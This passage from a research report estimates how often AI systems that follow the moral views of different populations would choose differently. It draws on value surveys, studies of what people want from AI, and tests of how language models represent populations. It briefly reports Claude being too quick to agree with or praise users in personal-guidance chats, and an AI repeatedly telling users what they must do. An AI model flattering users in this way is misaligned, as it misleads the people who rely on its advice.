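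Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later had a computer search the same archive for words associated with the seven rules, which extended the analysis to 256 societies. In *Moral Universals*, they report signs of most of the rules in most societies and in every region. The computer could cover far more text than human readers, but counting words is a crude way to find out what people approve of, because a passage about cattle thieves contains words about property whether the society despises or admires them.

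*Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment, lists other problems with archives of this sort: missing information, unrepresentative selection of societies and outdated coding schemes. An anthropologist who never mentions fairness may have found no rule about it or may not have asked. Still, such errors seem unlikely to produce approval of the same behaviours in societies on every continent, so the broad result is probably right. It is also consistent with other evidence, such as the appearance of versions of the Golden Rule in Confucian and Buddhist texts as well as Western ones, and the finding that players in all 42 countries studied ranked three trolley problems in the same order.

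A shared list of rules settles few decisions. An official who can give a job to her cousin or to a better-qualified stranger has to choose between family and fairness. Two societies that accept both rules can rank them differently and reach opposite verdicts. Seven rules can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and a full account would also have to include how much of one good people would give up for another. People can also disagree about what a single rule means. Warriors and pacifists both admire courage, but they may count very different acts as courageous.

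Societies can disagree because they judge in the same way. If people everywhere defer to their local authorities, they will disagree when those authorities do. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approves of it, and found substantial evidence for this pattern in five small-scale and two large-scale societies.

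Shared rules make some disagreements very unlikely. Two faithful AI systems would hardly ever disagree about whether to rob a neighbour for fun, since no rule on Curry's list favours it. Disagreements are more likely when acceptable goals conflict.

### Where facts end and values begin

The definition of a fundamental disagreement assumes that people can tell a factual question from a moral one. Abortion shows how hard this can be. Fitzpatrick lists whether a foetus is a person among the non-moral questions that realists can use to explain disagreement. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, mentions the moral status of the foetus in a relativist's list of disagreements that differences in belief or circumstances can't explain. Whether a foetus can feel pain is a factual question, but deciding whether it counts as a person seems to involve deciding how people ought to treat it.

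Religious beliefs raise a similar problem. If one side condemns an act because it believes that God forbids it, the dispute may be about whether God exists and forbids the act, which is a question of fact. On that view, many disagreements about sex and the end of life are about facts rather than basic values. But an AI system has no evidence that would settle the question for both believers and non-believers. A factual dispute that nobody can resolve is therefore much like a difference in values when estimating how often two systems would choose differently.

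People may also form beliefs that fit their verdicts. A person who already opposes the death penalty may be quicker to accept that it doesn't deter murder. Correcting that belief may not change the person's verdict, because they may find another reason for it. Wainryb's participants changed their answers, but they only had to imagine different facts. People who learn that they were wrong about something they care about might be more stubborn.

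Dilemmas such as those in the Moral Machine avoid some of these problems because they stipulate what will happen. When countries disagree about pushing a man off a bridge to save five people, the disagreement is less likely to be about consequences than when they disagree about abortion. But participants may still doubt that one man's body could stop a trolley.

The World Values Survey's ratings of acts, like Pew's and Gallup's questions about moral acceptability, record only people's verdicts, so they can't show how much of the gap between two countries or parties would remain if everyone had the same information. A better survey would also ask people in two countries which factual beliefs their verdict on an act rests on, and what their verdict would be if the other country's beliefs were true.

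## What different populations ask of AI, and what current models give them

Someone who thinks divorce is wrong may still want an AI assistant to help a friend fill in the papers. Surveys of moral judgments don't cover how people think an AI system should behave, but several recent studies do. Others test how well language models represent the morals of a particular population, which a system would have to do before it could serve that population faithfully.

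### What 1,500 people told an AI to do

PRISM is a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers across 75 countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. It asked them to imagine instructing an AI and to describe, in two to five sentences, how the AI should always behave and what they didn't want to see. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the replies using a list of about 50 values, marking whether each writer wanted the value, rejected it or had mixed feelings.

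Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of the writers. Next came kindness and support (23%), usefulness and politeness (22% each), and protection from harm (21%). These figures understate how many people care about each value, because the replies averaged 40 words and people may have left out qualities they take for granted.

People who agree that AI should be truthful can mean different things by it. Most just used words such as "accurate" or "factual" without explaining them. Among those who did explain, some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on experts or reputable sources. A few wanted it to report unpopular claims and ignore political correctness. These people would want different answers to a question about vaccines. In one PRISM conversation that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked, a user dismissed accurate replies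 about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Two AI systems could therefore give different answers to populations that both ask for the truth.

People disagreed about two other matters. Of the 229 who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it, 76 rejected it and 22 had mixed feelings. Some asked for an assistant that talks like a friend, and others found that creepy. Of the 162 replies that mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will discuss or help with, 106 were in favour, 38 against and 18 mixed. One person objected that a model had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

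A setting could resolve most of the dispute about human-like behaviour, since each user can choose the tone of their own assistant. Many people wrote their instructions this way, asking for one thing by default and another on request. Disputes about guardrails are harder to resolve with a setting, because someone who wants an AI to refuse to help terrorists wants that refusal to apply to every user.

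The study reveals little about politics because its regressions, which estimate how each of the writers' characteristics relates to their requests, leave out political views. But the replies show that people with opposing politics can both ask for neutrality. About 18% of the writers did not want the AI to influence users or take sides. Some of them worried about a "woke/liberal" slant, and others about a white, male and Eurocentric one. An answer that seems neutral to one group might seem slanted to the other.

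### Regional differences in those instructions

The table lists the regional differences that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight, adjusted for characteristics such as age, gender and education. The standardized gaps are approximations calculated from their figures. The p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the region were no different from the rest.

| Region | Value | Difference in the share asking for it (percentage points) | Standardized gap (*d*) | p-value |
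|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | Caution and critical thinking | +21 | 0.6 | Below 0.001 |
| Nordic countries | Adapting to the user or situation | +19 | 0.6 | Below 0.001 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Central and Eastern Europe | Adapting to the user or situation | +9 | 0.3 | 0.040 or 0.051 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Presenting diverse views | −8 | 0.3 | 0.020 or 0.051 |

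Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the last two differences significant, but the tables in their appendix give both a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Those tables contain about 70 regional comparisons, so three or four should fall below the limit by chance. The German and Nordic results are strong enough to remain significant after a correction for this, but the others may not be.

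These results do not mean that any region as a whole wants something different from the rest of the world. Latin Americans mentioned truthfulness less often, but they did not ask for a dishonest AI. Even the larger regional gaps explain little of the variation between individuals. If a tenth of the sample comes from a region whose average is 0.6 standard deviations above that of the rest, region accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

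The appendix does contain one result where a region may lean the opposite way from respondents overall. Among people who took a clear position on human-like behaviour, 63% wanted it. Those from Germanic Europe were an estimated 43 points less likely to want it, which would mean most of them opposed it. This estimate comes from a small group and is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 6 to 80 points. On guardrails, no region differed significantly from the English-speaking countries, but with only 162 replies across nine regions, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

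Individual traits mattered about as much as region. Men were 12.5 points less likely than others to ask for kindness and support. People with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and about 11 points less likely to ask for politeness.

Two problems probably make the regions look more alike than they are. First, the coding was only moderately reliable, and random coding errors blur differences between groups. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the replies, the agreement between the two coders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Second, the sample excludes anyone who doesn't speak English and covers poorer regions thinly, with participants from only one country in Africa and two in South America.

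Countries, like individuals, can agree on a word but differ on what it means. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, a study in which Nigerians, Germans and Japanese all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians took this to mean good answers, while the Germans and Japanese took it to mean answers that suit the individual student.

### Choosing between AI systems in four countries

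People can ask for truthfulness, privacy and fairness all at once, so a wish list doesn't show what they would give up. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied these trade-offs with 829 participants from the United States (246), Germany (228), China (205) and Australia (150). Each participant imagined using AI for a medical diagnosis, a loan application or a course of study, and then chose 11 times between two systems. Each system had four principles, drawn at random from 11 common in AI ethics guidelines. If people often pick the system that protects privacy, whatever else it offers, the analysis gives privacy a high weight.

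Privacy had the highest weight overall (0.23), followed by fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Sustainability and solidarity had the lowest. The weight on privacy was 0.37 in Australia, 0.23 in Germany and 0.08 in China. The weight on avoiding harm in the same three countries was 0.36, 0.20 and 0.04. Americans valued trust more than average and were close to the average on everything else.

The system's purpose mattered about as much as the respondent's country. Avoiding harm gained 0.15 in importance when people imagined a medical diagnosis, and fairness gained 0.11 when they imagined a loan, where it became the most important principle. A developer could learn more from this study by knowing that a user is applying for a loan than by knowing only that the user is German.

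Country and purpose together still explained little. Carroll and colleagues used a pseudo-R² to measure how well their model predicted people's choices, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.027 when everyone had the same weights and 0.046 when the weights could vary with country and purpose. The improvement was statistically significant but required 55 extra coefficients. The version without country or purpose scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes complexity and which the team used to choose among other models.

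Sorting people by their choices worked better, raising the figure to 0.073. The team found four types of participant, and the table shows roughly how common each was in each country, based on the team's estimates.

| Type | United States | Germany | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts privacy first | 16% | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| Puts avoiding harm first | 5% | 14% | 17% | 3% |
| Values most principles moderately | 29% | 30% | 27% | 26% |
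| Has almost no preferences | 50% | 40% | 35% | 64% |

All four types exist in every country, and the last is the most common everywhere. Differences between the countries account for only about 5% of the variation in who belongs to it.

Carroll and colleagues call this last group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members trust institutions to oversee AI, since the one principle they clearly favoured was responsibility. Another possible explanation is that many of them clicked without reading. Careless answering would also affect the comparison with China, where the weights were lower on nine of the 11 principles. In this kind of analysis, people who choose less consistently get smaller weights on everything, even if they care as much as others do. The Chinese participants also came from a different online panel. The study is therefore better evidence about which principles people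 in each country rank highest (fairness and transparency in China) than about how much Chinese users care about ethics in general.

The principles are also too vague to show what people would want in a particular case. A system "designed to be fair in operation" appeals to almost anyone, including people who disagree about whether a bank should consider an applicant's postcode. Because the analysis did not include political views, it can't show whether people on the left and right want different things from AI.

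### Asking the public about a model's rules

Developers have also consulted the public directly. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a short written list of principles. Its Collective Constitutional AI project (2024) used public input to write such a list, but all the participants were US citizens, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out. The project can't show whether people in another country would have written different principles.

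OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behavior OpenAI wants from the models (*Collective alignment*, 2025). OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the document, and changed parts of it in response to the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, puts the agreement at 80% and says the participants were originally from more than 50 countries.

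If those figures are right, countries averaged about 20 participants each, so the margin of error for one country's percentage would be nearly 20 points. Overall agreement of 80% could mean that people in every country agree with most of the document, or that half of the countries agree with nearly all of it and the other half with only 60%. The consultation is encouraging for OpenAI but weak evidence that populations want the same thing. People may also agree with a general rule and object to how a model applies it, as the many meanings of "truthfulness" in PRISM suggest.

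Most developers use a simpler method. They show people two or more answers from a model, ask which is best, and train the model to produce answers like the winners. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduces a dataset called Community Alignment, finds that language models tend to give similar answers each time, so the options may all express similar values. Suppose a user asks whether to move abroad for a job or stay near ageing parents, and every answer recommends following one's ambitions. A person who puts family first can only choose the best-written version of advice they reject, so the developer learns nothing about their values.

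*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead used answers generated to differ from each other, and found that models learned diverse preferences better from people's choices among them. Its dataset covers English, Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and about two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 of the questions, at least ten people judged the answers, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences in the questions they saw. This overlap doesn't by itself show how much of the disagreement is related to country or politics.

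The flaw also affects how to interpret older data. If the options expressed nearly the same values, different populations would have seemed to want much the same AI even if they didn't.

### Three different tests of a model

Suppose a user asks a language model whether a couple who no longer love each other may divorce. If the user asks in English without further instructions, the reply is the model's default. The user could also ask in Urdu, or ask in English and tell the model to answer as most people in Pakistan would. Researchers have tested all three approaches, and each measures something different.

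Australia and Pakistan differ so widely on divorce that no single default can match both. A mismatch with one country therefore doesn't prove that the model can't serve people there. A reply in Urdu shows whether the model adjusts to the language, but language is a poor guide to a population's moral views. Christians in Spain and Latin America, for example, can both speak Spanish but differ over abortion. Only the third test measures fidelity directly, because the model is told whom to represent.

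### Default answers

Models from different countries have tended to share the same defaults. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and Western models, largely by bringing together experiments from 2024 and 2025. In one 2024 experiment, models had to choose between two good things. They preferred truth to loyalty in 93% of cases, the long term to the short term in 84%, and the community to the individual in 72%. The Chinese model Qwen2-72B had much the same priorities as Western models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B.

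These priorities would suit some populations better than others. A model that almost always puts truth first would advise someone to report a colleague's small fraud, and people who place great weight on loyalty may disagree. But to know whose moral judgments the models' answers match, we would need people's answers to the same dilemmas as well as these percentages.

Surveys designed for humans allow a closer comparison between models and people. Liu and colleagues report that, in 2024 research, the major models' answers to the World Values Survey resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In another 2024 study, which used a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, the models gave more weight than people do to universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction, and less to achievement, power and security.

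Liu and colleagues also compared smaller models' answers with survey answers from the United States and China. Their measure of mismatch is 0 when a model gives each answer as often as people do, and rises as the two diverge. It averaged 1.28 for the Llama 3 family on the American answers and 1.35 on the Chinese ones. For the French Mistral family, it was 0.93 and 0.92. The mismatch therefore depended more on the model family than on the country. In both countries, the models matched people under 30 worst, so a model's default answers can fit a country overall but fit its young adults poorly.

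Models' default ranking of values also changed when researchers made a dilemma worse over several steps. Claude models and the Chinese GLM-4-Air were fairly steady, while Llama and the Chinese DeepSeek models fluctuated, so whether a company was Chinese or American was again a poor guide. The models continued to treat care for others as important, but the weight they gave authority varied more as the stakes rose.

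All of these models are older than the assistants people use in late 2026, and some are far smaller. Chinese and Western models might have become more or less alike since then.

### Answers in other languages

The Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars were among the first that researchers gave language models. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with average human preferences worldwide. It tested the models only in English, and comparing them with a single worldwide average can't show which population a model resembles.

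Two papers from 2024 added other languages. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* adapted the dilemmas so that researchers could compare a model's choices with those of people in particular countries. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* found that the models' preferences differed from people's, sometimes very strongly, and that the same model's preferences could vary by language.

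A model that changes its answer with the language does not necessarily reflect the views of that language's speakers more faithfully. If it spares the old more often in Japanese than in English, it may have absorbed something from Japanese text, or it may just be worse at Japanese. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 reasoned about ethical problems fairly consistently in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, while other models showed more bias outside English. This suggests some of the variation came from weaker command of the language, which newer models may have largely overcome.

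Extra training in a language can bring a model's answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were closest to American opinion. A version with additional Chinese training, Llama-3-Chinese-8B-Instruct, came close to Chinese opinion instead, and the training did little to improve its fit with Americans. This is only one pair of models, but it is better evidence than a change of language alone, because comparing the answers with human ones shows the direction of the change.

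Matching the Moral Machine results would be an odd goal for an AI system, because the game doesn't let players ask for equal treatment. A model that refused to choose between a man and a woman would score badly against the results, even though most of the Americans and Britons Bigman and Gray surveyed favored treating the two equally.

### Answers on behalf of a population

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, tested whether models reproduce differences in moral views between countries. They used 19 questions from the World Values Survey in 55 countries, and eight from a 2013 Pew survey in 39. For each country and topic, they measured the probability a model assigned to each of two opposite sentences, such as that divorce in Pakistan is always justifiable and that it is never justifiable. The model's score was the difference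 between the two. They repeated this with five pairs of opposites and two kinds of sentence, and averaged the results.

The table compares the people with the models. Scores run from −1 (never justifiable, or unacceptable) to 1 (always justifiable, or acceptable).

| | Average score | Average variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| People, World Values Survey | −0.58 | 0.075 |
| Five models, same topics | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.004 to 0.021 |
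| People, Pew | −0.24 | 0.138 |
| Five models, same topics | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.006 to 0.032 |

The models' answers made the world seem more permissive and more united than it is. Homosexuality is one of the topics that divide countries most, with a variance of 0.209 in people's answers, but the variance was at most 0.018 in any model's answers. Two of the models placed it among the topics on which countries agree most.

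For these figures, the team counted people who gave no answer to the World Values Survey as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so they appear stricter than people who said "never justifiable". This lowers the human average, and it makes countries look further apart if some have more missing answers than others. The probability a model gives to a sentence is also a different kind of quantity from a survey rating, so it is hard to know how wide the models' range should be.

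Two other results avoid the problem of units and support the same conclusion. No model showed a significant correlation between how much a topic divided countries in its scores and how much it divided them in the surveys. When asked directly whether people in two countries judged a topic similarly, the models were right about half the time, which is no better than chance.

Mohammadi and colleagues write about "current" models, but they tested GPT-2 Medium and Large, OPT-125M, BLOOM-560M and a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters. The largest has 774 million parameters, and none resembles an assistant that people would now ask for moral advice. Their paper shows how small models fail, but not that a current assistant would fail in the same way. A current assistant may well correctly report that Nigerians and Swedes disagree about homosexuality.

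Liu and colleagues report an experiment by Cao and colleagues that used somewhat larger models. Cao and colleagues asked models to predict how people in a given country had answered questions from the World Values Survey. To check whether the models used information about the country, they then replaced its name with another at random, but still compared the predictions with the original country's answers. If a model does use that information, the swap should make its predictions worse. The table gives the similarity between predicted and real answers, where 1 means identical. The last two columns are for models with extra training on survey data.

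| Model | Wrong country | Right country | Wrong country, after training | Right country, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.764 | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.599 | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 |

Before the extra training, naming the right country improved the models' predictions by at most 0.014, because the models gave nearly the same answer for everyone. The small gain is partly explained by the overlap between countries' answers, which means a guess based on the wrong country is often close. After the training, naming the right country improved predictions by 0.015 to 0.037, which shows that the models had been missing some of the differences between countries.

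Most of the benefit of training came from learning how people in general spread their answers across the options, rather than how people in particular countries do. Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 0.613 to 0.786 even when the researchers gave it the wrong country, and the right one added only another 0.037. Before this training, the Instruct model also did much worse than the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore make it less accurate about public opinion, though two versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

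Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that telling later models such as GPT-4o which country to represent brought their answers closer to local opinion in 71% to 81% of countries. It made no improvement in the other 19% to 29%.

A model can score well on similarity to a population's views and still get the majority wrong. Suppose 55% of a population think an act is wrong. A model that estimates 75% is off by 20 points but identifies the majority correctly. A model that estimates 48% is off by only seven points, but a system that followed its estimate would side with the minority. For a system that follows majorities, the useful test is how often the model identifies the majority on questions that closely divide a country.

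The evidence on political groups is thinner. In another experiment in Liu and colleagues' review, GPT-4o and the Chinese models GLM-4-Air and Doubao 1.5 Pro predicted Americans' survey answers from their demographic details and ideology. Agreement with the real answers, again measured by kappa, was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for the other two, barely better than chance. Having the models reason in stages about each person's likely personality raised kappa to 0.15 for GPT-4o and GLM and 0.09 for Doubao.

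Most of the variation in values lies within the parties, so even a model with perfect information about Democrats and Republicans would often be wrong about a particular voter. These low scores therefore don't show that the models represent the parties inaccurately. Predicting each party's average view is easier, and it is the task that matters for a system serving the party as a whole.

Correct predictions would not be enough for fidelity either, since a system can predict a population's views and still follow its own default when it acts. In the 2024 dilemmas between two good things, explicit guidelines changed models' choices more effectively than examples did. Someone building an assistant for Pakistan would therefore probably do better to write what Pakistanis think about divorce into its instructions than to name only the country.

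## Estimating how often AI systems serving different populations would choose differently

An AI system that followed the Swedish majority would choose differently from one that followed the Indonesian majority in roughly 2% of everyday chats. For one system that followed Democrats and another that followed Republicans, the figure is roughly 1.4%. These are middle estimates with wide ranges, from about 0.3% to 10% for the countries and from 0.1% to 7% for the parties. The survey percentages behind them are fairly solid. The least certain input is how often people's requests to AI raise moral questions, which has to be estimated from studies of other things.

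### Whose view the system follows

The examples so far mostly assume that a system follows the majority of its population. Such a system gives everyone the same answer and overrides the minority, even a minority of 49%.

A system can instead follow each user's own view. An assistant for Swedes would help one Swede place a bet and another avoid casinos. The divergence rate is then the chance that two users, one drawn at random from each population, would want different choices.

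An AI system can follow a user's ethics and still disagree with the user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude, the company's AI model, was too quick to agree or praise in 9% of chats in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25% of those about relationships. If a man believes in treating his wife fairly, an assistant that hears only his side of a quarrel and blames her serves him badly.

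A weighted compromise counts some views more than others, usually the ones people hold most strongly. Suppose those who object to an act care twice as much about it as those who accept it. The system then refuses to help whenever objectors make up more than a third of the population.

A developer could also make a system give each answer as often as the population does. Two such systems would differ as often as two random individuals do, so the same formula covers both. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) criticizes earlier tests of language models for looking only at majority opinion, and introduces a test based on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum.

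### The formula for two random people

Suppose a share *p* of one population and a share *q* of another favour some option. Pick one person at random from each. They disagree if the first is in favour and the second isn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*), or if the second is in favour and the first isn't, which has probability *q*(1 − *p*). The cross-group rate is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

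Two people from the first population disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two from the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these is *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*². Subtracting it from the cross-group rate leaves

*p*² + *q*² − 2*pq* = (*p* − *q*)²

This is how much disagreement the difference between the populations adds to what already exists inside them.

| Shares in favour | Two people from different populations disagree | Two people from the first disagree | Two people from the second disagree | Majority-following systems differ |
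|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 38% | 32% | 42% | Never |
| 55% and 45% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% | Always |
| 90% and 10% | 82% | 18% | 18% | Always |

Because the gap is squared, small gaps add very little disagreement. A gap of ten percentage points adds one point, while a gap of 80 adds 64. The 55% and 45% row shows that the rules can give very different results. Users in these two populations disagree almost as much with people in their own population as with people in the other, yet the two majority-following systems would give opposite answers every time.

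### Five kinds of decision

No single rate applies to everything an AI system does, so the estimate sorts decisions into five kinds:

- **No moral content:** fixing a spreadsheet formula or converting a recipe to metric units. Faithful systems may word their answers differently, but not for moral reasons.
- **Shared rules:** whether to help someone empty a confused relative's bank account. Almost everyone gives the same answer.
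- **Trade-offs of degree:** how frank to be in a job reference for a likeable but unreliable former colleague. Most people value both honesty and kindness but put different weights on them.
- **Contested personal morality:** whether it is all right to have an abortion, gamble or leave a marriage. Large groups hold opposite views.
- **Allocation between groups:** whether a charity should spend its last $5,000 on local families or on poorer ones abroad.

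The overall rate at which two systems differ is the sum of *f* × *D* over the five kinds of decision, where *f* is the share of decisions of a given kind and *D* is how often the systems differ on that kind.

### How often chats raise moral questions

The broadest evidence comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to sort 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. The model classed 44.0% as subjective, meaning that the reply depended mostly on interpretation rather than facts.

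That figure far overstates the share of moral decisions. The values Claude expressed most often in these conversations were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Users most often expressed authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and many of those who wanted authenticity were asking for help with marketing or fiction. A request for a livelier product description is subjective, but Swedes and Indonesians have no moral reason to want different descriptions.

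Open conflict over values was much rarer. Claude resisted the user's values in 5.4% of the subjective conversations, or about 2.4% of all conversations. It resisted strongly mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. These cases are a reasonable guide to how often shared rules come up. In another 6.6% of the subjective conversations (2.9% of all), Claude acknowledged what the user cared about but suggested a different way to see it, typically when discussing mental health or relationships.

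The Anthropic study of personal guidance is more recent and more relevant to this estimate. The researchers started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that roughly 6% asked for guidance. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Ethics was one of the five smaller domains, so it made up at most 11% of guidance conversations, or about 0.65% of all conversations.

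But moral questions also turn up under other headings. A question about whether to leave a spouse, for example, would probably be counted under relationships. Relationships and the five smaller domains, which include ethics, parenting and spirituality, together make up at most 2.1% of all chats. The study excluded questions about opinions in general, such as whether abortion is wrong, so the true maximum for contested personal morality could be somewhat higher.

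Data on ChatGPT suggest similarly small numbers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, compared with 10.2% for tutoring or teaching. But the scheme has no category for moral questions, so a student's essay on euthanasia would probably count as writing or tutoring.

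*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI repeatedly ruled on a user's spending, drug use, dating or gaming, and told them what they "should" and "must" do. Some ran to more than 200 exchanges. The estimate counts each chat as one decision, so it understates the number of moral verdicts in conversations like these. The topics also overlap only slightly with those pollsters ask about.

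The table gives the shares used in the estimate. Only the figure for shared rules comes fairly directly from data. The others are assumptions.

| Kind of decision | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral content | 96.7% | 91.5% | 78% | What remains after the other four |
| Shared rules | 2% | 2% | 2% | Claude's resistance to users' values, 2.4% of chats |
| Trade-offs of degree | 1% | 5% | 15% | Assumed; the middle is close to the share of chats that seek personal guidance |
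| Contested personal morality | 0.2% | 1% | 3% | Assumed; the high figure is the 2.1% ceiling plus an allowance for general opinion questions |
| Allocation between groups | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | A guess |

The middle figure for trade-offs could be too high, because many people who ask about their health or career face no moral choice, or too low, because trade-offs also arise in ordinary writing tasks such as the job reference. In the high scenario, 22% of chats have some moral content, which is half the share that Huang and colleagues classed as subjective. The true share is probably not much higher.

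All of these studies cover consumer chats. An AI agent that writes software makes many choices, most of them with no moral content, and counting each one as a decision would lower all the rates below.

### Contested acts in the two cases

Sweden and Indonesia are one of the most divided pairs in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026), so their rate is roughly the maximum for two countries. The American figures come from Evans and Corichi, whose surveys covered 15 acts, including all nine in the international survey. The party estimate uses ten of the 15, seven of which are also in the country estimate.

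The table gives the percentage of each group who call an act wrong or unacceptable, and the chance that two random people, one from each group, disagree. Every other answer, including "not a moral issue", counts as acceptance. Bold marks acts on which the majorities disagree. A dash means the estimate for that pair of groups doesn't use the act.

| Act | Sweden | Indonesia | Chance of disagreement | Democrats | Republicans | Chance of disagreement |
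|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 5% | 93% | **89%** | 20% | 59% | **55%** |
| Having an abortion | 5% | 93% | **89%** | 24% | 71% | **61%** |
| Viewing pornography | 36% | 85% | **60%** | 39% | 65% | **53%** |
| Gambling | 32% | 89% | **64%** | 24% | 33% | 41% |
| Getting a divorce | 4% | 45% | 45% | 13% | 33% | 37% |
| Using contraceptives | 1% | 28% | 28% | 7% | 9% | 15% |
| Married people having an affair | 77% | 92% | 27% | 88% | 93% | 17% |
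| Drinking alcohol | 7% | 83% | **78%** | – | – | – |
| Using marijuana | 59% | 91% | 43% | – | – | – |
| The death penalty | – | – | – | 48% | 20% | 49% |
| Spanking children | – | – | – | 35% | 12% | 39% |
| Being extremely rich | – | – | – | 29% | 7% | 32% |
| **Average** | | | 58% | | | 40% |

Systems that followed the national majorities would differ on five of the nine acts (56%), and those that followed the party majorities on three of ten (30%).

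Two random people from the same country also disagree about these ten acts an average of 24% of the time, in both Sweden and Indonesia. A random Swede and a random Indonesian disagree 34 percentage points more often than that. Two random Democrats disagree 35% of the time and two random Republicans 32%, while a Democrat and a Republican disagree only about seven points more often than two people from the same party. So knowing that two Americans support different parties does little to predict whether they disagree about these acts.

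How often systems that follow each party's majority would choose differently depends heavily on the poll. In Pew's survey, 48% of Democrats call the death penalty wrong, just short of a majority, so the parties count as agreeing. In Gallup's poll, they are on opposite sides. Of the 20 acts in Gallup's poll, five clearly divide the parties and six are too close to call, so the systems could differ on anywhere from 25% to 55% of them.

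The disagreement rate for random individuals is steadier, because a shift of a few points can flip a majority but hardly changes how often two individuals disagree. On the 16 Gallup acts with percentages for both parties, a random Democrat and a random Republican disagree 43% of the time, close to the 40% from Pew's questions.

Under a compromise that counts objectors double, the systems disagree about some different acts, but the total number changes little. For Sweden and Indonesia, the number stays at five. The two systems would now agree about pornography, because more than a third of Swedes object to it, but disagree about divorce. For the parties, the number rises from three to four, because their systems would now agree about pornography but disagree about the death penalty and spanking. The Republican figures for gambling and divorce, both 33%, are almost exactly at the one-third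 threshold.

Most pairs of countries agree more often than Sweden and Indonesia do. Across all pairs of the 25 countries surveyed, the majorities disagree on an average of 32% of the nine acts. Of the seven acts used in both estimates, the American parties disagree on three, and a typical pair of countries disagrees on about two.

### Trade-offs and allocation

Surveys don't directly measure how often the majorities of two groups would choose differently on trade-offs, but the standardized gap between the groups' averages allows a rough estimate. This is because the majorities oppose each other only when the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls between those averages. Where that line falls depends on the details of the case, such as how much trouble it would be for someone to return a lost wallet.

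Assume that opinions in each group follow a bell curve, that the lines are spread across cases as widely as people's opinions, and that they centre midway between the two averages. The chance of opposing majorities is then

2Φ(*d*/2) − 1

The systems would choose differently in 20% of cases for a gap of 0.5 and in 31% for a gap of 0.8. If the lines were spread twice as widely, both rates would roughly halve.

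Democrats and Republicans probably differ by about 0.5 on a typical trade-off, since the gaps between left and right on the moral foundations range from about 0.3 to 0.8. For Sweden and Indonesia, 0.8 seems reasonable because they are further apart than most pairs of countries. Both figures are assumptions, because no study has put the same everyday trade-offs to these four groups.

The rate for allocation decisions is even harder to estimate. The average respondent favoured the closer person in every country that Cappelen and colleagues surveyed, so majority-following systems would probably choose the same recipient in most cases. But if the more distant person were much needier, the majority in one population could favour that person while the majority in another still favoured the closer one. The estimate uses an assumed rate of 20%, with a range from 0% to 50%. It counts two systems as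 differing only if they choose different recipients, because almost any two populations would differ every time if a difference of a few dollars counted.

### Low, middle and high totals

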